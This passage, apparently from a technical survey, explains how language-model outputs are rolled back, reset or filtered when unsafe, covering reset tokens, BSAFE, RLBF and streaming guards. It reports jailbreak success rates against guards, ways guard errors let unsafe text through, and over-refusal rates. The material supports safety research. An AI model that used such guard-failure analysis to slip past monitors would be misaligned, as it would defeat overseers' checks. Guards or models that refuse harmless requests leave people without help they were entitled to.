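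A simplified version of this idea goes back to just before the largest drop in the value function. Suppose the estimated values after successive sentences are 0.8, 0.75, 0.2, 0.15 and 0. The guard model flags the text after the fifth sentence, but the largest drop came with the third. Deleting the last three sentences returns the text to a value of 0.75, so an unchanged retry would succeed three times in four on average. If the system deleted only the fifth, the value would be 0.15 and the retry would succeed about one time in seven.

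*RBCBF* reports fewer harmful answers and far fewer repeats of the same violation than earlier rollback methods, in tests with prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Such a rule should help most with these prompts, because they push the model back toward the same content after a short rollback. The rule needs reliable risk estimates along the whole text, whereas a fixed window needs only one correct alarm. It also can't help much if the value was already close to zero at the prompt, because then no prefix is a good place to return to.

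### Units of grammar

Code and other formal text have natural rollback points. *ITERGEN* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2025) lets a programmer move forward and backward through a text by units of its grammar, such as a word, a sentence or a column name. In one use, a model writes a database query and the program pauses after each table or column name. If the name doesn't exist in the database, the program deletes it and has the model write another, up to 20 times.

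The model in this test always chose the most probable token, a method known as greedy decoding. An unchanged retry then produces exactly the same text, however far back it starts. IterGen therefore penalizes tokens that it has already deleted. It multiplies a token's probability by

(1 − γ)^m

where m is the number of times the system has backtracked over that token and γ is the strength of the penalty. With γ = 0.3, a token with probability 0.6 falls to 0.42 after one failure and to 0.21 after three, at which point an alternative with probability 0.25 overtakes it.

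The researchers varied the penalty on 400 queries with a small Qwen model. Without it, 27.8% of the queries were correct, the same as for a system that enforced the grammar but couldn't backtrack. With the penalty (γ) at 0.3 or above, 34.3% were correct, and the share that ran without an error rose from 46.0% to 58.75%. Backtracking therefore produced more correct queries than the grammar-only system only when the penalty made the retry different.

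The penalty can also make good candidates less likely. If the model writes a nonexistent table name that shares its first token with a real one, the penalty lowers the real name's probability too. Ugare and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can distort the model's distribution at the first token after a rollback.

IterGen can also stop models from revealing email addresses in their training data. Nine models each revealed the correct address for 45 to 67 of 100 people without IterGen, and for none with it. The system generated only about four to seven extra tokens per prompt, because it could delete an address and keep the rest of the text. But the check blocked only exact matches with a list of known addresses, so parts of a private address could still appear.

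Going back one unit is enough only if the mistake lies in that unit. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that goes back different distances for different errors. It checks a model's tool calls, which are instructions to other programs, such as "look up order 17". If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, Agent-C deletes only that argument. If the complete call violates a policy, Agent-C goes back to the name of the tool.

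Suppose a shop requires customers to identify themselves before an agent reads their orders. If the model tries to look up an order too early, changing the order number won't help. The model has to call a different tool first, so the system must go back far enough to replace the tool's name. If the model instead tries to send a refund to the wrong account, replacing the account would be enough. Agent-C goes back to the tool's name in that case too, which wastes a few tokens but still allows the correction.

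Agent-C translates the policy into logic and uses a solver as a process verifier, checking whether any sequence of later calls could still comply. If the attempts run out, Agent-C issues an error call that changes nothing and records possible reasons for the failure. The model receives these reasons before its next attempt. Agent-C can always issue this call, but a chatbot in the middle of a harmful sentence may have no acceptable token.

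Fine-grained rollback requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide. With such models, Agent-C requests the entire call again. In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, this still raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The design ensures 100% compliance as long as the developer has written the policy correctly and the shop's records are accurate.

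### Do clever rollback points beat simple ones?

Programs are a convenient test of this question because a computer can run them and report where they fail. In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write code one line at a time and checked it after each line. When a check failed, the system first returned to the line named in the error message. After two failures in a row at the same place, it returned to the statement where the model had been least certain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities.

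The system also multiplied the weight of the failed continuation by 0.9 before each retry. The comparison below used CodeLlama 7B on 164 Python problems, with at most 1,536 generated tokens per problem.

| Rule | Problems solved | Tokens generated | Rollbacks per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from the beginning | 23.17% | 1,224 | – |
| Return to the reported line | 32.32% | 935 | 72 |
| Reported line, then most uncertain statement | 41.46% | 644 | 13 |

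The simple rule generated only about 13 tokens per rollback, roughly one line of code, so it seems to have kept rewriting the same line. This happens when a program fails several lines after the mistake. For example, a function may store a list in the wrong order on line 3 but produce no visible error until line 9, and rewriting line 9 won't fix it.

The combined rule solved four of 90 harder competition problems (4.44%), while each of the others solved two (2.22%). These are too few to support a conclusion.

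In a separate test of the components, CodeLlama solved 23% of the problems without rollback. It solved 33% when the system returned to the reported line, 27% when it returned only to uncertain statements, and 39% when it combined the two. The location of the error was therefore more useful than the model's uncertainty. The increase from 33% to 39% amounts to about ten problems in a single run.

Removing the penalty on failed continuations reduced the combined result only from 39% to 37%. This is puzzling because the study used greedy decoding by default, so an unpenalized retry should have produced the same code from any rollback point, as it did in IterGen.

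Even if the improvement is real, uncertainty may not be the cause. After two failures, the combined rule abandons the reported line and usually has a chance to go back further. A rule that deleted five more lines might have done just as well, but the study doesn't include one. A system could also double the distance after each failure, which requires no estimate of where the problem began. Going back 10, 20, 40 and then 80 tokens means rewriting 150 tokens in total, less than twice the longest rollback.

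Uncertainty may be an even weaker guide for safety. In the code experiments, syntax errors had an average uncertainty of 1.85, but the more common mistake of using an undefined name had only 0.94, so errors can occur where uncertainty is fairly low. A model that has been tricked into helping with a harmful request may begin with "Sure" at a probability of 95%. Because uncertainty is low at that token, a search for the most uncertain point would miss the word that committed the model to the rest of the answer.

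## Can a model be trained to discard its own unsafe draft?

A developer can train the language model to signal that its own draft has become unsafe, instead of relying on an outside checker to decide when to go back.

### The reset token

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. They add a reset token to the model's vocabulary. After emitting it, the model starts its answer over. The software that delivers the answer removes everything up to and including the reset token, so the user receives only the second draft.

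The unsafe draft stays in the model's context, so the model still takes it as input while writing the replacement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this can help the model write something safer.

The training method assumes at most one reset per answer. If the model could delete text any number of times, training would have to treat writing as a long sequence of decisions, and the standard training methods for chat models don't obviously fit that. In the rare case that a model resets more than once, the software keeps only the text after the last reset token.

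Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. Each safety example consists of a prompt, a safe answer and an unsafe answer. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, checks random openings of the unsafe answer until it finds one that is already unsafe. Training then maximizes

log p(reset token + safe answer | prompt + unsafe opening) + log p(safe answer | prompt).

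The unsafe opening appears only as input, to the right of the conditioning bar, so the model learns to react to it without learning to write it.

The second stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. It uses two kinds of pair:

- An unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer is preferred to the complete unsafe answer.
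- A safe answer is preferred to its own opening followed by a reset and an unsafe answer.

The two texts in each pair start with the same words. DPO depends only on the ratio of the two texts' probabilities, so the probability of the shared opening cancels out. These pairs therefore train the model in what to do after an unsafe opening, but don't directly train it to avoid one.

In the training pairs, a needless reset always leads to an unsafe answer, so the model never learns to avoid replacing one safe draft with another. Zhang and colleagues mention pairs that would teach this but leave them out for simplicity.

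### Safety, helpfulness and delay

The training set had 12,260 pairs for general helpfulness and 1,367 for safety. In early experiments, an equal mix had made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, starting from versions without prior safety training, and compared them with baselines trained on the same data but without the reset token. The test set had 1,033 harmful requests.

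| Model and training | Unsafe answers | Answers with a reset | Helpfulness (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, baseline | 10.8% | – | 5.20 |
| Gemma, reset token, first stage only | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.88 |
| Gemma, reset token, both stages | 6.1% | 60.6% | 4.96 |
| Llama, baseline | 5.2% | – | 6.68 |
| Llama, reset token, first stage only | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6.82 |
| Llama, reset token, both stages | 1.5% | 49.9% | 7.12 |

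The first stage did little because the models rarely used the token. After both stages, Llama's unsafe answers fell from about 54 to about 15. Helpfulness rose for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma. Llama Guard 2 selected the training examples and also classified the answers, so the results don't count any harm it fails to detect.

Most of the resets were probably unnecessary. Llama reset half of its answers, although the baseline was unsafe only 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also made Llama's reset token much less likely, and at the strongest setting the share of unsafe answers doubled to about 3%. If that setting suppressed nearly all resets, only about one reset in 30 had prevented an unsafe answer. In one of their examples, the first draft already refuses the request, but the model resets and refuses again.

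On these harmful requests, resets delayed the first useful token by an average of one second and reduced throughput by about 12%. Throughput barely changed on ordinary prompts.

At run time, a developer can adjust how readily the model resets by adding a number b, called a logit bias, to the reset token's score before the softmax. This multiplies the token's odds by e^b. With b = −5, a reset with probability 0.9 falls to 0.06, but one with probability 0.9999 falls only to 0.985. A small negative bias therefore removes the doubtful resets and keeps the near-certain ones. In the experiment, it eliminated most of the delay and left safety at a similar level. A positive bias didn't make the model any safer, so a developer can't fix the model's failures to discard unsafe drafts just by making resets more likely.

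The reset models were also more robust than the baselines to prompts designed to defeat safety training, including some that targeted the reset token. Zhang and colleagues still consider the protection far from adequate.

### Recovering from unsafe reasoning

Later work applied the idea to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that drops both the reset token and the deletion. Two of the token's inventors worked on it. RECAP starts the model off with flawed reasoning from another model and uses reinforcement learning to reward a good final answer. The flawed reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones, so the model has to learn to correct both kinds of error.

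An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with RECAP gave safe answers to 88.8% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 72.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The helpfulness score on harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 78.0 to 91.9. Starting half of the prompts with flawed reasoning gave the best balance. When every safety prompt started that way, the model didn't learn to begin safely on its own.

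Prepared examples may not resemble the mistakes that a model makes in use. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) raises this objection to both the original reset token and RECAP, and collects mistakes from the model during training. A guard model labels each token of the model's reasoning. If it labels two tokens in a row unsafe, the system cuts the reasoning at the first one and stores the prefix. The model later continues from that prefix and earns a reward if its final answer is safe. The system discards the oldest prefixes as new ones arrive, so the model practices on its recent mistakes.

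Qwen3-8B trained with Self-ReSET gave safe answers 95.1% of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 80.2% for RECAP and 82.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-ReSET did much worse when harmful intent entered the reasoning gradually. Two models trained with it recovered in only 23.5% and 37% of these cases, although no other method exceeded 10.5%.

### Why a full reset can be wasteful

A full reset makes sense when the model should have refused the request, because the draft contains nothing worth keeping. It is wasteful when a long, useful answer contains one bad sentence, such as an insult in a comment after pages of correct code.

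Rewriting everything also risks new mistakes. Suppose each 20-token sentence has a 1% chance of being unsafe. A 600-token answer has 30 such sentences, so a complete rewrite has a 26% chance of containing at least one unsafe sentence, compared with 1% if the model rewrites only the bad sentence.

### BSAFE: marking and rewriting a passage

Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, train a model to replace only the faulty passage. After writing it, the model produces a correction in four parts:

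1. a token that signals a violation and names the policy, such as the one against racism
2. an exact copy of the faulty passage
3. a token that introduces the replacement
4. the replacement, after which the answer continues.

For training, Gemma 2 27B generated 128,000 questions with answers that begin normally and then turn harmful, along with a safe replacement for each harmful passage. The model being trained learns to write the correction but not the original harmful passage. It must still learn to copy that passage, so the training still includes writing harmful text in this one position. Sel and colleagues mixed in ordinary instructions and mathematics problems to preserve the model's other abilities.

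The BSAFE evaluation used 100 answers that start harmlessly and break off just after an unsafe passage begins. Gemma 2 9B continued unsafely in 52% of cases after ordinary instruction training and in 9% with BSAFE. A model described as using "reset" continued unsafely in 45%, but it followed a 2024 method by Qi and colleagues that trains a model to switch from harmful text to a refusal, so the comparison doesn't directly test the reset token of Zhang and colleagues. BSAFE changed scores on two mathematics benchmarks by at most half a point.

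Each policy has its own token, so a developer can set a separate logit bias for each. A medical researcher, for example, could switch off the rule against giving medical information and keep the others.

### Deleting a stated number of tokens

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), the model emits one token for the category of violation and, instead of copying the passage to be deleted, another for how many of the preceding tokens to delete. It then continues the answer. As with the reset token, the deleted text stays in the model's context. The delivery software holds back a small buffer of tokens so that it can delete them before they reach the user.

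This method, RLBF, generates less text than BSAFE but depends on the model getting the number right. A number that is too small leaves part of the unsafe passage in place, and one that is too large also deletes good text. With BSAFE, the software could find the passage by matching the copy against the draft.

RLBF also changes the training data. In a comparison judged by another model, answers from a model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2% of the time against an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Sel and colleagues therefore start with good answers from the model they want to train and insert an unsafe passage where it fits, so they know how much to delete and how the answer should continue. With this data, called BSAFE+, the win rate was 49.4%. The published description omits the inserted passage from the training input, presumably by mistake, since training on that input would teach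 the model to delete good text.

After supervised training on 300,000 of these examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning. A second language model, the critic, reads each answer and determines the reward.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Deletes a violation and continues well | +1 |
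| Deletes a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |

These rewards determine how sure the model should be before it deletes a passage. Let q be the probability that the passage is a violation, and suppose that the rest of the answer is safe and that every repair succeeds. Deleting the passage earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and keeping it earns (1 − q) − q. Deletion is better if q is above 3/7, or about 43%. If only half of the repairs succeed, the threshold rises to about 52%. A developer who wants the model to delete more readily could increase the penalty for leaving a violation in place.

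A repaired answer earns the same reward as one that was safe from the start, so training puts little pressure on a model that repairs reliably to avoid violations. The experiments are consistent with this. On harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, an ordinary instruction-tuned model gave unsafe answers 24% of the time and an RLBF model 1% of the time. When the researchers blocked the RLBF model's deletion tokens, its rate rose to 18%, so most of the improvement came from deletion. When they blocked deletion only in the middle of answers, the rate was 7%.

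Across five Gemma and Llama models, the rate on these requests was 24–28% with ordinary instruction training, 14–17% after supervised training on BSAFE+, and 1–2% with RLBF. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 0.3 points of the original models'. Training took about 800 GPU hours per model. A weaker critic, 82% accurate instead of about 98%, still brought the rate down to 2–4%. As with BSAFE, a developer can adjust the trigger separately for each category at run time.

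### A 600-token example

Suppose a model writes a 600-token answer that is fine except for its last sentence, which is 20 tokens long and unsafe. Assume that all three methods catch this sentence, each special token counts as one token, and replacement text is as long as the text it replaces.

| Method | Draft tokens discarded | Special tokens | Tokens copied | Tokens rewritten | Total generated |
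|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset token | 600 | 1 | 0 | 600 | 1,201 |
| BSAFE | 20 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 642 |
| RLBF | 20 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 622 |

The full reset doubles the work. A short refusal would take fewer tokens than a complete new answer, but the user would lose the 580 good ones. BSAFE and RLBF differ only by the 20-token copy. In the RLBF experiments, avoiding the copy and related overhead saved an average of about 73 tokens per corrected answer.

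An external filter that deleted the same 20 tokens would need 620 generated tokens, plus the computation for its checks.

### Trained backtracking or an external filter?

A model trained to reset needs no separate checker. It already computes a probability for the reset token at every step, so it can reset at any point without extra work. An external guard model takes up memory and time. *MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) points out that a guard can double the memory required if it is also a large language model.

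The trained model also has its unsafe draft in context when it tries again, whereas an external filter needs an addition such as CARE's self-criticism to give the model information about its mistake.

One experiment by Zhang and colleagues compares the two approaches fairly directly. With random sampling, the Llama baseline gave unsafe answers 14.4% of the time and the reset model 2.8%. Even the safer of two baseline answers was unsafe more often than a single answer from the reset model. If the baseline's failures had been independent, both answers would have been unsafe only 2.1% of the time, so the failures must have clustered on certain prompts.

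However, a trained model is harder to update than an external filter. A logit bias can make it more or less sensitive to a known category of harm, but adding a new category requires retraining. Further training for other purposes can also weaken the behavior. BSAFE limits this by holding the probabilities of the special tokens close to their original values wherever the original model was likely to use them.

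A trained model may also fail to discard an unsafe draft. In one example from the reset-token experiments, the model writes a threatening letter to an actor and never resets. A model can miss harm even when its internal state contains the information needed to detect it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 9B continue answers that already contained 500 tokens of harmful text. The original model refused at most 1.3% of the time, and a version trained to refuse partway through an answer refused 47–61% of the time. A linear classifier applied to the original model's internal state detected the harm in nearly every case.

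Training also doesn't guarantee that the second draft is acceptable. Llama gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the harmful requests and reset on 49.9% of them, so at most about 3% of its second drafts were unsafe, even if every unsafe answer followed a reset. For Gemma, the same calculation gives a limit of about 10%. Llama's results are good, but they come from one set of prompts. An external filter can withhold every text that its guard model hasn't accepted, although this only guarantees that the released text passed the guard model's check.

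### Using both

The simplest combination is to have a guard model check the trained model's answers. If the trained model leaves 1.5% of answers unsafe and the guard misses one unsafe answer in ten, 0.15% of all answers will be unsafe and get through, provided the two models' errors are independent. They probably aren't independent if the same guard model selected the training examples, so a different guard would be better. The guard's false alarms would add to the trained model's needless resets.

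The system can also insert the reset token itself when the guard model detects harm that the generating model has missed. The generating model then writes a second draft with the first in its context. If the filter always permits the reset token, the model can also continue from a dead end, where every ordinary token fails. But a model trained for a single reset may reach another dead end in its second draft, so the system still needs a fallback.

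An outside program can also decide when to check, while the model does the checking. In Any-Depth Alignment, the program pauses the answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and inserts the markers that normally open the model's turn in a conversation. The model then writes up to 20 tokens on a separate branch. If they contain a refusal, the system shows it and stops. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues the original answer. This requires no retraining but works less well with models that have had weaker safety training. The linear classifier avoids the extra writing and worked well even with those models.

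Jiang and Pan's method, MetaDefense, instead trains the model to classify its own partial answer as harmful or harmless. The system repeats this check after at most about 32 tokens, and sooner if the model was less confident that the text was harmless. Like Any-Depth Alignment, it stops the answer when it detects harm. Either method's check could trigger a rollback instead, which would keep the good part of a long answer.

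## Does catching unsafe text early give better answers and fewer retries?

A filter that stops a draft after ten words wastes little work, and the text before those words can probably still lead to a good answer. Stopping the same draft after 200 words discards more, and every nearby rollback point may already be unrecoverable. But ten words are often too few to judge. "To open a lock without a key" could begin advice for someone locked out of their own flat, and a filter that rejects it would lose a good answer.

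The timing of a check therefore affects both how often the filter is wrong and how many of the model's possible continuations are unsafe when the system tries again.

### How filter errors build up over retries

Suppose a filter catches 95% of unsafe continuations and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. The system returns to a rollback point, writes a continuation, and repeats this until the filter accepts one. If a share u of the continuations from that point are unsafe, the filter accepts a try with probability

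A = 0.95 · (1 − u) + 0.05 · u.

The system then needs 1/A tries on average, and the unsafe share of the accepted texts is 0.05 · u / A.

| Unsafe continuations (u) | Average tries | Unsafe share of accepted texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2 | 5% |
| 90% | 7.1 | 32% |
| 99% | 17 | 84% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, 1,000 tries produce 990 unsafe texts and 10 safe ones. The filter accepts about 50 of the unsafe texts and nine or ten of the safe ones, so most of what it accepts is unsafe.

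Acceptance divides the odds that a text is unsafe by 0.95/0.05, or 19, so odds of 99 to 1 become about 5 to 1. A developer who wants at most 1% of accepted texts to be unsafe needs a rollback point from which no more than about 16% of continuations are unsafe.

Limiting the number of retries helps only partly. With u at 99% and up to five tries, the system returns an unsafe text 22% of the time, a safe one 4% of the time, and nothing 74% of the time. With a single try, it would return an unsafe text only 5% of the time.

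These figures assume that the tries are independent and that the error rates are the same at every rollback point. Random draws from one prefix are independent, but a 5% error rate is an average over many prefixes, and errors tend to cluster at particular ones. In an extreme case, the filter might miss every unsafe continuation from one prefix in twenty and none from the others. With u at 99%, only about 5% of accepted texts would then be unsafe, but the average number of tries would rise from 17 to about 100. Clustered false alarms can be worse, because if the filter rejects every safe continuation from some prefix, only unsafe text can pass.

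The calculation also shows that a weak early check can beat a strong late one. Suppose an early check catches only 80% of unsafe text and rejects 10% of safe text, but only 30% of continuations from its rollback point are unsafe. The system then needs 1.4 tries on average, and 8.7% of accepted texts are unsafe. If a late check has the original error rates but 90% of continuations from its rollback point are unsafe, the system needs 7.1 tries on average, and 32% of accepted texts are unsafe.

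However, the late check could also send the system back to the early rollback point. It would then need 1.5 tries and leave only 2.2% unsafe, a better result than the early check's. So the rollback point matters more than when the unsafe text is detected, which fits CARE's finding that one retry from further back beat 28 from nearby. Early detection lets the system return to a good rollback point with little wasted work and before the user has read the text.

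### How often a safe answer sets off an alarm

The more often a filter checks an answer, the more chances it has to reject a good one. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each of ten independent checks, 40% of safe answers would set off at least one alarm. Even a rate of 0.1% per token would flag 18% of safe 200-token answers.

The exact value function avoids this build-up. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit that covers the whole response, however many tokens it contains. For a prompt with safety probability p, the chance that a safe response ever dips below the threshold c is at most

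c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, this limit is about 4.8%. The proof uses a martingale theorem, but simple counting gives the same limit. Suppose the model writes 1,000 responses to the prompt, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. When a response first drops below 0.3, its chance of a safe ending is under 30%, so the responses that ever drop below 0.3 include fewer than three safe ones for every seven unsafe ones. At most 100 unsafe responses can drop that low, so at most about 43 safe ones can, which is 4.8% of 900.

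The limit rises quickly with a stricter threshold (higher c) or a riskier prompt (lower p). It is 44% for c = 0.8 and p = 0.9, and 43% for c = 0.3 and p = 0.5. Once c reaches p, the formula gives 100% or more, so it provides no useful limit. The same calculation applies to a mixture of prompts if p is the overall share of safe answers. On HH-RLHF, where 84% of unfiltered answers were harmless, a threshold of 0.3 would disturb at most 8.2% of the safe ones.

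This limit isn't guaranteed to hold when the value function is estimated, so Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold c from data. They collect safe answers from the unfiltered model and record the lowest estimated value in each. They then set c so that at most a chosen share α of these minimums fall below it, with a small correction for sample size. With 860 safe answers and α = 5%, at most 42 may fall below c. The average false-alarm rate on new safe answers is then at most α, even if the estimator is poor, provided the new answers resemble the old ones.

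With a poor estimator, the filter needs a low threshold to keep this guarantee, so it catches little. At α = 5%, it made HH-RLHF answers no safer. Harmlessness improved only at settings that allow the filter to disturb a quarter or more of the safe answers.

In value-filtered decoding, a false alarm changes only a token and the answer continues, but if a guard model stops the answer at the first alarm, the user loses the whole answer.

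### Does the filter improve as the answer gets longer?

Einbinder and colleagues tested their estimator on each quarter of a response, averaging its scores over the quarter and using a fixed threshold of 0.5. Recall is the share of unsafe responses the estimator flags. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy they report.

| Dataset and measure | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
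|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, recall | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| HH-RLHF, false alarms | 3.4% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, recall | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, false alarms | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| BeaverTails, recall | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| BeaverTails, false alarms | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% |

On BeaverTails, the estimator caught many more unsafe responses when it waited for the second quarter. The figures correspond to 1,000 responses, 115 of them unsafe. The estimator flagged 61 of the unsafe responses in the first quarter and 82 in the second. If the system replaced every flagged response until one passed, and the new responses were like the old ones, 5.8% of the final answers would be unsafe with the first-quarter check and 3.7% with the second.

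On PKU-SafeRLHF, waiting made almost no difference. Many of those answers may be decided in their opening words, when the model either refuses or agrees to help.

The first quarter also had fewer false alarms than the second or third on all three datasets, probably because most answers are safe and an estimator with little evidence therefore gives most openings a high value. At a fixed threshold, the weakness of an early check is therefore missed harm. A developer could raise the threshold for the first part of an answer to catch some of that harm, but this would cause more false alarms.

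Recall fell in the last quarter of the answer on every dataset, so the end wasn't the best place to check either. This may be because harmful answers often close with harmless remarks or warnings. An exact value function would still reflect the earlier harm. The estimated probabilities were also inaccurate throughout, differing from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

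These results provide little evidence about the first ten tokens. The longest HH-RLHF answers were about 2,000 characters long, so a quarter of one is roughly a paragraph.

### Checking a few tokens at a time

In one variant of CBF-LLM, Llama 3 drafts a block of several tokens before the filter applies its usual rule to the complete block. The system keeps drafting until K blocks have passed, then draws one of them, favoring those with a higher probability under the model. A block containing a word that lowers h can still pass if the rest of the block raises h again.

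Miyaoka and Inoue tested this with three-token blocks and γ = 0.2 on the same task as the one-token version, which was to continue Reddit posts in a positive tone. They compared it with blockwise best-of-K, a method from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that drafts K blocks and takes the highest-scoring one without rejecting any.

| K | Method | Texts not positive | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
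|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | CBF-LLM | 0% | 0.722 | 0.157 |
| 2 | Best-of-K | 30% | 0.592 | 0.309 |
| 4 | CBF-LLM | 0% | 0.718 | 0.333 |
| 4 | Best-of-K | 2% | 0.695 | 0.655 |
| 5 | CBF-LLM | 0% | 0.727 | 0.419 |
| 5 | Best-of-K | 0% | 0.701 | 1.05 |

The filter helps most at K = 2, where best-of-K often has no positive block to choose from. The same sentiment classifier probably counted the failures, which would make its zero failures less impressive, because the rule never accepts a block that makes h negative.

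The better naturalness scores may come from how CBF-LLM selects a block. The model already drafts probable blocks more often, and the final draw favors them again. Counting the probability twice has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, which usually makes text more conventional.

The experiment can't show how much the waiting itself helps, because it doesn't include a one-token filter under the same conditions. The naturalness scores in the earlier one-token test seem to be on a different scale, since even unfiltered Llama 3 scored only 0.375 there.

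Three-token blocks are also too short for the sentence that motivated the variant, "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" A block that ends at "clumsy" fails before the model generates the compliment. Longer blocks would solve this, but each rejection would then discard more text. The search for K passing blocks still has no limit, so it would never end at a prefix with no passing block.

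### Guards that judge every token

A streaming guard checks an answer for safety while another model is still generating it. Qwen3Guard-Stream does this with a small classifier that labels each new token as safe or unsafe based on the text so far. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical false alarm, in which a streaming guard blocks the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word even though the answer is about preventing overdoses.

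Their system, FreoStream, adds a second check that considers where the text is going.

1. A fast guard judges every token.
2. When it flags one, a verifier predicts a summary of the rest of the answer.
3. The verifier reasons about the text so far together with this prediction, and gives its own judgment.
4. The system blocks the answer only if the verifier also finds it unsafe.

The verifier is the same small model as the guard, plus a set of extra weights. To train it, Wang and colleagues cut answers off at random points and had GPT-4o write a summary of what would follow and an argument about safety. They had another model compare each summary with the real continuation, and discarded the examples that didn't match. They also improved the fast guard using only the part of this training signal that pointed in the same direction as its ordinary safety training.

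The guards were tested on GPT-4o's answers to harmless requests that sounded dangerous and to disguised harmful requests.

| Guard | Harmless requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion parameters | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | 11.4% | 24.0% |
| FreoStream without the verifier | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% |

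The verifier removed three quarters of the refusals and raised the share of attacks that got through by only half a percentage point. Requiring two alarms can only increase the number of missed attacks, so the small increase suggests that the verifier rarely clears harmful text. The refusal rates would probably be much lower in ordinary use, because these requests were chosen to be difficult.

The generating model keeps writing while the verifier works, which saves time. But the verifier can produce up to 1,024 tokens before it decides, so the user may read well past the flagged word unless the system holds back the new text.

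Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, take a guard model built for finished texts and make it work on partial ones without further training of the guard. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal state into a large number of features, most of which are zero at any moment. For each feature, they compare its peak activation in safe and unsafe examples and compute

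(average in unsafe texts − average in safe texts) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

They keep the highest-scoring features, typically 32. At each token, the system multiplies each feature's activation by its score, adds the results, and stops the answer if the total exceeds a threshold.

NExT-Guard had an average F1 score of 84.3 on three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best of the other streaming guards. F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect. The lead comes almost entirely from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the best competitor scored 63.7. On Aegis 2.0 the two were about equal, and on BeaverTails NExT-Guard scored lower, at 81.2 to 84.6.

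Fang and colleagues also studied when the guards raise alarms. People marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers. NExT-Guard tended to stop close to that token, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and another guard, SCM-7B, often stopped much earlier. Fang and colleagues conclude that these last two guards react to isolated keywords.

That may be right, and the refusal rates in the FreoStream test also suggest it. But a good forecaster would also raise an alarm before the first unsafe word if the answer later turned unsafe, so only the alarms on safe answers can distinguish foresight from oversensitivity. An alarm near the first unsafe token is more useful for backtracking, because it helps locate the text to delete.

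### Predicting failure before the unsafe words appear

In control engineering, reachability analysis identifies the states from which a system will end in failure. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies it to offensive language. The paper assumes greedy decoding, so each prefix determines the rest of the answer and therefore whether offensive text will follow.

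A classifier gives each partial text a probability of being offensive, and the text's score is 0.5 minus that probability. The score is zero or below if the text is at least as likely to be offensive as not. For each prefix, a small network then predicts

R(x) = the lowest score that the text will have from x onward.

If R(x) is zero or below, the monitor raises an alarm. The network makes this prediction from the language model's internal state for the latest token, so it doesn't have to generate the future text.

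Karnik and Bansal trained the network in two ways. One works backward through the text, setting R for each prefix to roughly the lower of its own score and R for the next prefix. The other uses only the score of the finished text. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Training method | Offensive answers caught | False alarms on other answers | Average position of first correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
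| Backward through the text | 98.5% | 25.0% | token 10 |
| Finished text only | 96.0% | 16.1% | token 13 |

Across five language models, the average position was between tokens 7 and 12 with backward training and between tokens 10 and 29 with the simpler method. Karnik and Bansal report that backward training gives an average warning of 7 to 10 tokens. In one example, a story about a footballer, the monitor raises an alarm several words before another character insults him.

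The false alarms are a serious problem because most answers aren't offensive. On the BeaverTails test prompts, the classifier rated 14% of Llama 2's answers as offensive. If the error rates in the table apply there, backward training would give 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones per 1,000 answers, while the simpler method would give about 135 and 138.

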